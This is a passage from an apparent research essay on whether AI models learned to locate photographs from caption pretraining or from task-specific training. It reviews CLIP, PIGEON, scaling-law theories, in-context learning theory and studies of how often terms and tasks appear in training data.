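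A second user repeated the test with the same pictures and also got three location guesses out of five. With the message "Here is a picture", the user got none out of five. The user pointed out that "This picture was taken" normally comes before a place or a date. They also got similar behaviour from GPT-4o-mini, a small model less likely to have been trained on the game with reinforcement learning.

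Three out of five against none out of five is weak evidence, since chance alone would produce a split that uneven about one time in six. But faul_sname then ran 175 trials on o4-mini, with five attempts at each combination of seven messages (one of them empty) and five photographs. "This picture was taken" led to the most location guesses, and "Here is a picture" tied for the fewest.

If practice at GeoGuessr had made o3 treat every landscape as a round of the game, the wording should matter less than it does. The effect of the wording, and GPT-4o-mini's similar behaviour, make more sense if the models were finishing a sentence that usually ends in a place or a date, which they could have learned to do from captions alone. Pretraining could also explain the mentions of GeoGuessr, because players discuss the game at length online. After one answer dwelt on soil composition, faul_sname wondered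 whether the training data had included transcripts of people streaming the game. The preference for roads is harder to explain this way, which slightly supports Kang's view.

A model's written reasoning is weak evidence of how it was trained. Georgia Tech (2026) quotes a researcher who thinks the models implicitly recognise a place such as Italy and then look for supporting evidence, some of it real and some made up. Hays's lecture likewise calls their explanations rationalisations. In addition, the experiment measures how readily a model starts guessing, and post-training could change that without making the guesses more accurate.

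faul_sname's final estimate was 25% that OpenAI had trained o3 on exactly the GeoGuessr task, and 35% for explanations other than that one and the following. The other 40% went to the possibility that o3 learned the skill from captions, then happened to make a GeoGuessr-style guess in later training, and reward made this a habit. This caption explanation needs no location exercise at any stage, only some rewarded questions that are easier to answer if you know the place, such as which species of tree a photograph shows. Locating photographs would then have been a subtask in reinforcement learning as well as in pretraining.

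### What developers have reported

CLIP is the best-documented early case. OpenAI trained it only to match 400 million images with their captions. In 2021, OpenAI's researchers built a test called Country211 from geotagged Flickr photographs, with 100 test pictures from each of 211 countries. For each model they compared, they trained a simple classifier to name the country from the model's internal activity. The best version of CLIP got 46.4% right, compared with 23.7% for the best model without caption training, a large image classifier.

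Comparing smaller models of similar design is more informative. ResNet-50, a standard network trained to sort pictures into object categories, scored 11.7%, and CLIP's version of it scored 25.3%. A version trained to predict the caption word by word, which is closer to how today's chat models learn, scored 19.0%. CLIP was trained on far more pictures than the ordinary ResNet-50, so the captions may not explain the whole difference. The classifier also learned from labelled examples, so these scores show only that the information was present inside the models, which is the lowest of the four degrees of access.

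CLIP can also locate pictures without that help, when asked to choose the best fit from many captions that name places. *Learning Generalized Zero-Shot Learners for Open-Domain Image Geolocalization* (2023) tested this on IM2GPS, a standard set of photographs. CLIP placed 27.0% of them within 25 km and 71.7% within 750 km. PlaNet, Google's specialised system from 2016, placed 24.5% and 53.6%. The best specialised system of 2022 placed 48.1% within 25 km, well ahead of CLIP, but its 75.6% within 750 km was only slightly higher. Training on captions had evidently taught CLIP a lot about regions but less about exact places.

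OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) covers the company's first widely available chat model that could accept images. It describes pretraining on text and images from the internet and licensed sources, followed by post-training on human preferences. The card does not mention training on location. OpenAI did test whether the model could locate photographs, and treated this ability as a privacy risk and as evidence of the model's "world knowledge". The card reports that in most cases the model could not narrow the location further than the city. This suggests that OpenAI found the skill rather than planned it, but the card describes training in only two sentences, and licensed photographs may well have come with place names.

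*GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking*, which is unusually open among more recent documents, reports that both models were trained to locate photographs. They earned rewards for "GeoGuess" answers that another language model judged to mean the same as the correct one. The developers also collected over 10 billion pairs of images and text, rebalanced them using a vocabulary that included proper nouns, and had a model rewrite captions while keeping their facts. Their account of the pretraining data does not mention coordinates from image files. They believed that pretraining arguably set the upper limit on what reinforcement learning could achieve.

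GLM-4.5V was rewarded for locating photographs during training. It had the highest average accuracy of the open-weight models tested by Qian and colleagues, at 34.71%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 56.32%. Gemini may have had similar training, and the two models differ in many other ways.

A better test would use a chat model whose training data are public at every stage, so that anyone could search them for location exercises. Nobody seems to have published such a test. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) comes closest in examining the data. It uses a language model to extract countries from the captions in large image datasets, which shows which places the captions mention but not how well a model trained on them can locate a photograph. The study also tried to locate the images directly with two specialised open models. The better one, GeoCLIP, had low accuracy at naming the country, so training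 a model for the task does not guarantee that it will succeed on ordinary web pictures.

### What training on the task adds

Comparing a model before and after task-specific training gives some idea of how much it could already do. A small gain suggests that the skill was already easy to elicit, or that the training was poor. A large gain from a few thousand examples suggests that the model already had most of the skill, but that it was hard to elicit. If the same gain takes millions of examples, the model probably learned much of the skill from them.

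The 2023 study of CLIP made one such comparison by training CLIP further on Street View images with artificial captions stating where they came from. This improved accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points, depending on how far off a guess could be and still count as correct. The gain is small, though the test photographs came from Flickr and looked quite different from Street View images.

Haas, Skreta and colleagues (2023), in *PIGEON*, went much further. This is the Stanford system Kang had in mind, and it also starts from CLIP. The researchers divided the world into cells and added a layer that predicts which cell a four-image panorama belongs to. They also continued CLIP's training on captions about region, climate and the side of the road people drive on. The training target gives partial credit to nearby cells. If dᵢ is the distance in kilometres from the photograph to the centre of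 cell i, and d* is the distance to the centre of the correct cell, then cell i gets the weight

wᵢ = exp(−(dᵢ − d*) / 75).

A cell whose centre is 75 km farther away than the correct one gets a weight of about 0.37, and one 750 km farther away gets a weight of almost zero. A final step refines the guess by comparing the picture with clusters of known locations.

PIGEON placed 40.4% of its guesses within 25 km, ranked in the top 0.01% of players in a blind trial, and won all six of its games against a leading professional. A sister model, PIGEOTTO, learned from over four million Flickr and Wikipedia photographs instead. On a test set of mostly unfamiliar places, its median error was less than a fifth of the previous best. Specialised training on this scale clearly helps a lot. In the tests by Mao and colleagues three years later, the best general model still scored below the expert players.

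Recent projects have used far less data. *GeoVista* trained a small general model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 2,000 worked examples and then on 12,000 examples for reinforcement learning, according to The Decoder's *GeoVista brings open-source AI geolocation to near parity with top commercial models*. The finished system can also search the web, which explains part of its performance. *Recognition through Reasoning* (2025) used 33,000 examples with written reasoning, and its presentation slides report that the model beat well-known open models trained on millions. Spread evenly over the Earth's land, 33,000 photographs would give one for about every 4,500 square kilometres. That is too few to teach a model what most towns look like, so it must have learned much of that in pretraining.

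However, a model can learn more from written reasoning than the number of photographs suggests. In Hays's lecture, one of the expert players says that a certain black-on-yellow road sign in Southeast Asia is found mainly in Malaysia. A model that learns this from a single example can use it to help place photographs from anywhere in Malaysia.

Further evidence is that, in reinforcement learning, a reward for naming the right city can only help a model that already names it sometimes. These projects use GRPO, an algorithm that has the model answer the same question several times and makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose the reward is 1 for the right city and 0 otherwise. If two of eight answers are right, they score 1 against an average of 0.25, so they become more likely. If all eight are wrong, none is above average and the model learns nothing, a problem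 the GLM developers also describe.

A reward that gives partial credit can work for a model that starts with less skill. In *GeoVista* (2025), the model did worse and used its tools less when it earned credit only for the right city than when it also earned partial credit for the right larger area. With a reward based on distance, one wrong guess is nearly always closer than another, so the model can learn from almost every photograph. Success with that kind of reward is weaker evidence of what the model could do before training.

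*HoloGeo* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to correct a bias towards landmarks. It rewards the model for getting the place right and for marking the same regions of the picture as the annotations, so that the model learns to use several clues instead of one conspicuous building. One would expect this bias if models had learned location from captions, because people photograph landmarks and name them. A model that had learned mainly from random stretches of road would be unlikely to acquire it.

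## Why training on text and captions could teach a subtask

Premises 1 and 2 depend on how much identifying the place lowers a model's penalty on the words of a caption, and on whether that reduction is large enough to build the skill.

### What a place is worth in a caption

The penalties given earlier used natural logarithms, but the arithmetic is easier in bits, which use logarithms to base 2:

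cost in bits = −log₂(the probability the model gave to the word that came next).

If the model gave the word a probability of one half, the loss on that word is one bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit.

In an invented example, a caption names one of 1,000 places, and the words before the name leave all of them equally likely. A model that ignores the picture gives each place a probability of 1 in 1,000, so its loss on the name is about 10 bits. A model that uses the roofs, the plants and the light to narrow the list to 20 places has a loss of about 4.3 bits. The reduction is about 5.6 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 50, because the list is 50 times shorter. If one caption in 20 is like this and the cues don't help with the others, the average reduction is about 0.28 bits per caption.

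The cues can help even if they are unreliable. If the right place is on the shortlist nine times in ten, the model can assign a tenth of its probability to the other 980 places. Its average loss is then about 5.4 bits, which is still about 4.6 bits lower than without the cues.

Now suppose one picture in 20 contains a clock. A twelve-hour dial has 720 readings to the nearest minute, so a model that can read the clock saves up to 9.5 bits when a caption states the time shown, more than it saved by recognising the place. But captions almost never state the time. If one in 2,000 captions for pictures with clocks does, the average saving over all captions is about 0.00024 bits, roughly 1/1,200 of the saving for places.

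The pressure to learn a skill is therefore the share of cases in which it helps multiplied by the bits it saves in each. The model may see millions of clocks, but training rewards it for reading them only when the reading changes a prediction. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) similarly treats the importance of a feature inside a network as its value for reducing the loss, which reflects how predictive, relevant and frequent the feature is.

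### Where the idea comes from

The GPT-2 paper made an early version of this argument for text. Radford and colleagues observed that a general system has to model p(output | input, task), the probability of an output given the input and the task. A single string of text can contain the task, the input and the output, such as an instruction to translate into French, followed by an English sentence and its French translation. A model that predicts the whole string has to predict the French part, which is what a translation system learns to do. So a model with the lowest possible loss on the text would also have the lowest possible loss on the translations in it.

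The argument concerns a perfect predictor, and Radford and colleagues acknowledged that approaching one was the hard part. In preliminary experiments on strings like these, large models learned several tasks, but much more slowly than with explicit supervision. They speculated that a large enough model would also learn tasks from ordinary web text. They printed examples of translation from their training data, including a writer who quotes a French sentence and adds the English in brackets.

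The same reasoning applies to a photograph captioned "Fishing boats at low tide, Whitby", where the picture is the input and the town is part of the output. The 5.6 bits in the invented example are a saving of this kind, because the caption names the place. If a caption gives only the local word for the boats, knowing the place still helps the model predict that word, but the place is never part of the output, so the GPT-2 argument does not imply that the model will be able to name the place.

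Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) used the word "sub-tasks" in a different sense in the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They described a model that picks up a broad set of skills in pretraining and later uses them to adapt to a task or recognise it. In the caption to their diagram, they wrote that "there are sometimes repeated sub-tasks embedded within a single sequence", and cautioned that the sequences shown are not meant to be representative. These sub-tasks appear one after another in the text, so a passage containing several of them already resembles a few-shot prompt. A subtask in Mis-Understandings' sense need not appear in the text at all. In a footnote, Brown, Mann and colleagues also leave open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one it encountered in training.

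### Which skills come first

A saving of 0.28 bits means little by itself, because a model has many other things to learn. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed a theory of which things a model learns first. They wanted to explain why loss falls smoothly as a model gets larger, while particular abilities can appear suddenly.

The theory has three parts. Prediction depends on a long list of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta, each of which the model either has or lacks. Some reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained model learns the most useful first. And the frequencies with which the quanta help prediction follow a power law, so that the k-th most used helps on a share of examples

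pₖ ∝ k^−(α+1),

where α is a positive constant. If every quantum saves the same amount whenever it helps, a model that has learned the first n of them still loses that amount on every example that needs a later one. Adding up the frequencies of all the later ones gives

L(n) − L(∞) ∝ n^−α,

where L(n) is the loss after n quanta and L(∞) is the loss that would remain after all of them. The loss is then a smooth power law even though the model gains each skill in a single step.

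The theory also predicts how much data a skill needs. Suppose the model must see at least 1,000 examples (an invented figure) in which a skill helps before it learns that skill. If the skill helps with one caption in a million, the training data must contain about a billion captions. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) builds on the theory and assumes that repeated passes over a dataset create no new rare skills. On that assumption, showing the model the same captions again would not make up for having too few.

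Michaud and colleagues come very close to the subtask account when they suggest that one could forecast a model's future abilities by estimating how often each skill would help prediction in the training data. This frequency is the same quantity as exposure, so clocks whose time no caption mentions don't count toward it. Their basic derivation ignores differences in usefulness, because it assumes every quantum reduces loss by the same amount, but they report that a range of other assumptions also lead to exact or approximate power laws.

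### Tests of the theory

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each, the network had to determine whether three particular bits, out of 100, contained an odd or an even number of ones. They made the subtasks' frequencies follow a power law, with the most common subtask appearing about 630 times as often as the hundredth most common. The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, each one abruptly, and the average loss fell smoothly. This shows that the theory can work when the data have the right structure, though here the researchers had built that structure in.

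The evidence from real language models was much weaker. In six Pythia models of different sizes, the loss fell with model size as a power law with an exponent of 0.083. If the quantization model is right, halving the part of the loss that training can remove would take about 4,000 times as many skills, so most of the skills a model could still learn would be very rare. But the loss on most individual words improved at several model sizes, whereas a single quantum should produce one sudden drop. The researchers suggested that most words draw on many quanta. They admitted that it might be simpler to assume that learning is smooth even at the smallest scale, and said discreteness was probably their riskiest assumption.

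They also tried to find the quanta. They took 10,000 words that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those for which training would push the model's weights in similar directions. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. When they ranked the groups by size, the sizes fell with a slope of −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08. They estimated the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is consistent with the theory but also with many others.

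Later work has made the power law less convincing as evidence. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict random walks on a random graph. Neither the walks nor the graph contained any power laws, but the loss still followed one. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, proposed a different mechanism, in which a model has to fit far more features into its internal representation than the representation has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. In their toy model, when the overlap was strong, the loss fell in inverse proportion to the width of the representation for a wide range of feature frequencies. Four families of language models fitted this pattern. This may not be the whole explanation either. A review, *Feature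 Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), points out that these measurements concern the models' output layer and don't identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network.

So we can't tell from a smooth power law in the loss whether models learn separate skills in order of use. But premise 2 requires only the weaker claim that a model tends to learn a skill sooner, or better, if the skill saves more bits over the training data as a whole. It doesn't depend on the power law or on sudden learning.

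### Frequency, difficulty and order

More recent experiments support that claim with some qualifications. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two unrelated skills, one of which came up a tenth as often as the other. The rarer skill took only about twice as long to learn, even though its training signal was ten times weaker. They attribute this to Adam, the widely used training algorithm in this experiment, which partly evens out strong and weak signals. The common skill dominates each update until the network has learned it, and then its signal fades and the rarer skill has more influence. In a simplified version with plain gradient descent, which doesn't even out the signals, the delay grew roughly in proportion to rarity. Frequency may therefore be a better guide to the order in which a model learns skills than to how long each takes.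 However, the experiment had only two skills, so it did not test how long a rare skill is delayed when thousands of others are more common.

Difficulty also matters, and it depends on what the model already knows. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, define the priority of a skill as

priority = demand ÷ conditional complexity.

Demand is the share of examples that require the skill, and conditional complexity is how hard the skill is to learn given the skills the network already has. Learning to compute the eighth power of a number is much easier for a network that can already square one. On 64 artificial problems of equal difficulty, the more frequent ones were usually learned earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and time of learning.

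The formula helps explain why photo location might be easy to learn. If a model can already distinguish scripts, building styles and vegetation, which help with other captions, it needs to learn little more than where each occurs. Caption collections are also broad, and *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) reports a related effect in a synthetic task, where networks sometimes had to train on a broad range of data to learn a narrow skill because that skill built on others.

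But a network can also skip the intermediate skill. Minniti and colleagues built tasks in which a composite problem used the answer to a component problem, and varied how often each came up. When the composite was only slightly more frequent than the component, the networks learned the component first. When it was five times as frequent, they mostly learned the composite directly. By analogy, a model that sees the Eiffel Tower labelled "Paris" many thousands of times may learn to caption the tower correctly without learning a general skill that would also work on an ordinary French street.

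Evidence from full-sized language models is only beginning to appear. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested nine models from four families at about 20 points during pretraining, which ran for up to a trillion words and word fragments. The 91 small tasks included copying a word, naming a country's capital, and translating a word and then reversing its letters. The models reached a fixed level of accuracy on the tasks in much the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between models, and they usually mastered the parts of a combined task before the whole. The similarity in order disappeared when the researchers instead recorded the point at which each model came close to its own best score.

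They criticise the quantization model for treating skills as independent and for finding quanta that people often wouldn't recognise as skills. But they did not count how often each task would have helped with the training text, which a direct test of premise 2 requires, so their results can't show whether the stable order comes from difficulty, frequency or both.

### How a prompt could select the skill

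Even if pretraining gives a model the skill, premise 4 still has to explain how a prompt calls it up. The best-known theory comes from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They suppose that a hidden "concept" governs each document in the training data and determines what tends to follow what. In short biographies, for example, a name leads to a nationality and then to an occupation. To predict the next word, the model has to work out which concept is in force, and it treats a prompt in the same way:

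p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt),

where the sum runs over all the concepts. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 rates "Polish" the most likely next word. Real biographies don't jump from one person's nationality to another person's name, so the prompt is strange text. Xie and colleagues proved that in their setting the model nevertheless settles on the right concept as the examples accumulate, provided that the concept is distinct enough from the others. In experiments on artificial data, models did learn from examples in the prompt, and this depended on the training data having such concepts.

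A plain question can be evidence of the task too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one in 1,000 documents with photographs consists of a picture, a question about where it was taken, and the answer, and that the words "Where is this?" are 5,000 times as likely in those documents as in the rest. Given the question, the model should assign odds of about five to one that the answer comes next. On this view, a short prompt works because it is enough to identify the task, and a long manual may add little, as Goedecke found for o3.

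Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, extended the theory to models trained imperfectly and to prompts with a limited number of examples. They concluded that, in their setting, learning from a prompt "is more about identifying the task than about learning it". They cite experiments by others in which giving the examples random labels barely hurt performance. GPT-3's results on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, suggest the same. It scored 64.3% with no worked examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. A few questions and answers on other subjects can't have taught it the missing facts, so they presumably helped by showing it what sort of answer to give.

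### What the theory leaves out

The proofs assume that the pretraining data includes the task in the prompt. Xie and colleagues state this as a formal condition. Wies and colleagues also require each task to have some minimum probability, and remark that without it the task would be nearly impossible for a model to recognise. In the invented example, if no document asks where a picture is from, the starting odds are zero, and no wording of the prompt can raise them.

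A subtask can fail this condition even if the model uses it constantly. A model that works out places in order to predict captions might compute something like

p(caption | picture) = Σ p(caption | place, picture) × p(place | picture),

where the sum runs over all the places. The second factor is the skill of photo location. But the model adds up over the places, and what it outputs is a caption. Xie and colleagues' theory explains how a prompt selects one kind of output rather than another, such as a biography rather than a recipe. It doesn't explain how a prompt could make the model output a quantity that it has so far used only on the way to something else.

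This matters little for photo location, because many captions name the place, but it matters much more for skills whose results people rarely write down. For example, a model might estimate a writer's age because age affects vocabulary, even though few texts state the age. Training could reward the two skills equally, as measured by frequency times usefulness. But the theory of prompting guarantees that a prompt can reach a skill only if people regularly write down its result.

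Models may well do better than the theory guarantees. Both proofs cover only pretraining, and post-training on thousands of different questions might teach a model to report things it previously used only internally. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) lists as open problems how a model acquires its concepts from the training data and how it uses the examples in a prompt to pick the right one.

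The theory suggests that the written guide in premise 3 would raise the starting odds above zero if it works through several photographs and gives each location, because the document would then show the task being done. But one blog among billions of documents would raise the odds very little, and Wies and colleagues' guarantee weakens as a task becomes rarer.

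## Whether skill rises with the amount of exposure

If the subtask account is right, models should be better at skills that helped more often in their training data. Several groups have counted items in the data and compared the counts with accuracy, and they nearly always find that accuracy rises with the count. But one could count three different things, and these studies don't count the one that the subtask account is about.

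For the multiplication problem 24 × 18 = 432, term frequency is how often numbers like 24 appear anywhere in the training text. Task frequency is how often the text poses the problem, as a worksheet does when it prints "24 × 18 =" and then the answer. Subtask use is how often knowing the product helps a model predict text that never poses the problem. For example, a model that can multiply can easily predict the total on an invoice for 24 chairs at $18 each.

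For a photograph of Whitby, the term frequency is how often the town's name appears, and the task frequency is how often someone asks where such a picture was taken and gets an answer. The subtask use is the number of captions that are easier to predict if the model recognises the town. Exposure, as defined earlier, includes both task frequency and subtask use, but the account's distinctive claim is about subtask use.

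### Numbers in sums

*Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) measured how often terms appeared in the text used to train language models. The models it studied are now dated, since the largest had only six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The researchers chose them because the developers had published the training text, an 800-gigabyte English collection called the Pile.

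They asked the largest model, GPT-J-6B, to multiply or add a first number below 100 and a second number from 1 to 50. For each first number they averaged the accuracy over all the second numbers, and then calculated

gap = accuracy for the most frequent tenth of first numbers − accuracy for the least frequent tenth.

| Task | Worked examples in the prompt | Average accuracy | Gap in percentage points |
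|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0 | 5.4% | 18.0 |
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9% | 77.6 |
| Multiplication | 16 | 40.9% | 73.3 |
| Addition | 0 | 1.6% | 8.4 |
| Addition | 2 | 88.2% | 16.8 |
| Addition | 16 | 88.6% | 16.4 |

The gap of 77.6 points is large, especially since even the "rare" numbers occur millions of times in the Pile. If a model had learned to multiply in general, its accuracy shouldn't depend on which numbers it is given. Razeghi and colleagues concluded that evaluations of reasoning are hard to interpret if they ignore the training data, which seems right.

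The gap in the table also depends a lot on the prompt. Without worked examples, GPT-J-6B got almost every addition wrong, so the gap couldn't be large. Two examples raised its accuracy to 88.2%, which suggests that it could already add but didn't when asked a plain question. Anyone who tested the model only with plain questions would have concluded that it couldn't add, and so that frequency hardly mattered for addition.

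In one of the other tasks, converting decades to years, the model was nearly perfect after eight examples and the gap was very small. The conversion only requires adding a zero, so once a model has found the rule, how often it has seen a particular number makes little difference.

The cause of the gap in multiplication is harder to identify. Common numbers tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to multiply, but this can't fully explain the gap, because accuracy was over 20 points higher for 24 than for 23. The number 24 is common partly because a day has 24 hours. Texts that mention 24 hours also mention 48 and 72, so the Pile probably contains more products of 24 than of 23, and more passages where knowing those products helps. Term frequency, task frequency and subtask use therefore rise together here, and the study can't separate their effects because it counted only occurrences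 of numbers, alone or near each other.

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, repeated the test on models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. They saved many copies of each model during training, and for each copy they counted only the text it had been trained on by then. They used the same sums and TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, for which they counted passages that mention everything important in a question and its answer.

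Models with fewer than a billion parameters did badly however often the relevant terms occurred, even with up to 16 worked examples. In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy began to correlate with term frequency after 65,000 steps, about 45% of the way through training. A model therefore needs enough capacity to make use of its exposure, so general ability explains part of the result.

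In multiplication, the gap in accuracy between common and rare numbers widened during training. Some widening was inevitable, since a model that gets everything wrong has no gap. But by the end of training, the models had not begun to catch up on the rarer numbers, although one might expect them to if they were gradually replacing remembered answers with a general method.

### Concepts in captions

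The most relevant counts for photographs come from Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They took 4,029 concepts, such as types of fish, aircraft and scenery, from 27 existing test sets and counted how often each appeared in five collections of captioned images. They searched the captions for each concept's name and used an image-tagging model to find pictures that showed it. Their main count includes only pairs in which both the picture and the caption matched.

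They then tested CLIP models trained on four of these collections. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of matching pairs),

where a and b depend on the model and its data. For one model trained on about 12 million pairs, accuracy averaged 45.65% on concepts with 100 to 1,000 matching pairs and 57.06% on those with 1,000 to 10,000. So about ten times as many examples went with a gain of 11.4 percentage points. If the line continued, another 11.4 points would take ten times as many again, or tens of thousands of pairs. Doubling the number of examples would add only about 3.4 points. The line can't continue for ever, as accuracy can't exceed 100%.

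If skill at locating photos follows a similar curve, a town with twice as many captioned photographs in the training data as its neighbour would be only slightly easier to recognise, and a few dozen test pictures would be too few to show the difference. Comparing tourist sites with ordinary streets would be a better test, because their numbers of captioned photographs may differ a thousandfold.

Udandarao and colleagues tested whether common concepts are easier only because the training data contain near copies of the test images. They examined a model trained on a set of 200 million images from which the 50 million most similar to the test sets had been removed. Accuracy fell substantially, but it still rose with the logarithm of the number of times a concept appeared in the training data. The same relation appeared in a model trained entirely on artificial images and captions. These are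 good controls for copying, but they don't show that frequency itself is the cause.

The relation is weaker in models trained on more data. On concepts for which the researchers found no matching pair, the model trained on 12 million pairs was right 16.48% of the time, while the best model trained on 400 million was right 60.44% of the time. Either the researchers' count missed many examples or the second model generalised from related concepts. The researchers suspected that the counts were unreliable near zero and left these concepts out of their main plots. Across 40 models, they also found that those with greater capacity were narrowing the gap between their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of common and less common objects, and their accuracy on 290 rare concepts. OpenAI's largest CLIP model in the comparison scored 75.5% on ImageNet and 45.3% on the rare concepts. A later model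 trained on filtered data scored 83.4% and 71.9%.

In the test, CLIP matches a picture with a concept's name, much as it matched pictures with captions in training. A photograph of a tench captioned "tench", which the study counts, is therefore almost an instance of the test task. Training on a photograph of the same fish captioned "Dad's best catch, June" may also reward the model for recognising the species, for example if tench are in season in June, but the study doesn't count that photograph.

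The counting method is even less suited to locations. The test sets include Country211, the country-naming test described earlier. To count a picture under the right country, the tagging model would first have to identify where it was taken. The published averages also combine 17 test sets, so they don't show whether accuracy on countries follows the same trend.

The study's check of its data points to a further difficulty. In 36.48% of the pairs in a collection from Flickr, the picture and caption shared none of the study's concepts. The researchers treat these pairs as misaligned, and suggest that Flickr captions often give context instead of describing what the picture shows. A picture of a tram captioned "Our second day in Lisbon" is a poor example for learning to recognise objects, but a very good one for learning to recognise Lisbon.

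### Common and rare versions of the same task

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, addressed the question more directly by varying how common the task was while keeping its difficulty roughly the same. One task was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. People on web forums often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, and Julius Caesar used a shift of 3. Other shifts are much rarer. In C4, a large public collection of web text, a shift of 13 is over 100 times as common as a shift of 12.

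The researchers told GPT-4 which shift a message used, showed it one example and asked it to decode the message. They did the same for other pairs of tasks:

| Task | Common version | GPT-4 accuracy | Rare version | GPT-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | shift of 3 | 76% | shift of 2 | 2% |
| Apply a formula | (9/5)x + 32 | 33% | (7/5)x + 31 | 0% |
| Form a word from a list | first letters | 76% | second letters | 3% |
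| Sort words | alphabetical order | 80% | reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Disguise a sentence | Pig Latin | 39% | "Boar Etruscan" | 13% |

Pig Latin moves the opening consonants of each word to the end and adds "ay". The researchers invented Boar Etruscan, which adds "uv" instead.

The cipher result is the most convincing because a person who can decode a shift of 3 can also decode a shift of 2, which requires less counting. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on shifts of 1, 3 and 13 but under 3% on the other 22. It had evidently learned something much narrower than how to decode shift ciphers. Captions could likewise teach a model individual landmarks, such as the Eiffel Tower in the earlier example, rather than a general skill.

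Some of the other pairs are less evenly matched in difficulty than they look. A person can take the second letter of a word as easily as the first, but a language model reads words in fragments and might find the first letter easier to extract. In the journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues gave the models a spelling test and found that the models knew the letters well, which makes such a difference less likely but doesn't rule it out.

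As a control, the 2023 paper also compares sorting numbers in ascending and descending order, where no effect of exposure is expected. "Alphabetical order" is about 150 times as common in C4 as its reverse, but "descending order" is only about 1.5 times as common as "ascending order". GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well both ways, at 82% for ascending and 80% for descending, so reversing an order isn't always hard for the model.

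The journal version, published in 2024, extended the tests to five models and found higher accuracy on common versions across seven pairs of tasks, though not for every model on every pair. It also tested likely and unlikely input text while keeping the task the same, and found little or no difference in accuracy on most tasks. The exception was giving the birthdays of public figures, which depends on the particular person having appeared in the training data. This may help reconcile the cipher results with those on multiplication. If a model has memorized the answers to individual multiplication problems, its accuracy will depend on which numbers it gets, whereas a model that has learned a method for one cipher can apply it to any message.

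McCoy and colleagues explain their results with Bayes' rule. A model looking for the most probable output is in effect maximising

p(input | output) × p(output).

In a cipher, only one message fits the input, so the first factor should determine the answer. But if the model has had little practice with a task, it estimates that factor poorly, and its answer depends more on which outputs are common in general. This would explain why GPT-4, asked to decode an ordinary sentence with a shift of 10, answered "To be or not to be". A model that guesses a famous beach when it can't identify the location from the landscape would be making the same kind of mistake.

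### Models that reason before answering

These results are from 2023 and early 2024, and the gaps have since shrunk considerably. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated five types of task with an early version of o1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. The model scored about the same on the common and rare versions. For example, it scored 100% when forming words from first letters and 99.9% when forming them from second letters.

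The researchers suspected that the tasks had become too easy to reveal a difference, so they made two of them harder. When all the words in a list began with the letter "i", o1 was again clearly better at sorting them alphabetically than in reverse. When the hidden messages were unlikely strings of words, it decoded a shift of 13 better than a shift of 12. It also wrote far more on the rare versions of the cipher and letter tasks than on the common ones, even when it got both right equally often. In the other three types of task the amount of writing hardly differed, so this measure gives only partial support.

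*Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested newer models on all 25 shifts, using 25 common seven-letter words for each. A model that could decode only shifts of 1, 3 and 13 would score 12%. Asked to reason step by step, the largest Llama 3.1 model scored 44.2%, GPT-4o 79.5%, and o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, 98.4% at its highest setting. o3-mini made 10 errors in 625 words, so even if all ten were on the other 22 shifts, it decoded more than 98% of the words on those shifts correctly. Single words are easier than the sentences in the earlier studies, but o3-mini had clearly learned to do more than the three popular ciphers.

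Chen and colleagues also showed models three unsolved examples, then had them write general instructions for the task and follow those instructions. This raised the Llama model's score to 61.4%, with larger gains on the less common shifts. They suggest this may be because the instructions explained what to do on reaching the end of the alphabet. Written steps seem to make up for a lack of practice with a particular version of a task.

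OpenAI trained o1 by reinforcement learning on reasoning problems it has not published, so part of the improvement may come from practice on similar puzzles. Either way, exposure to a particular version of a task matters less once a model can carry out a general procedure one step at a time. The model must still have learned what the steps require, but this is knowledge that is very common in text, such as the order of the alphabet.

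Photo location is less likely to benefit from this. A model that has never learned what the roofs in Whitby look like cannot work it out by following a procedure. Extra reasoning had only a modest effect on location scores, and the long manual did not improve o3's performance, which both fit this view. The amount of exposure may therefore matter more for locating photographs than it now does for ciphers.

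### What the counts leave out

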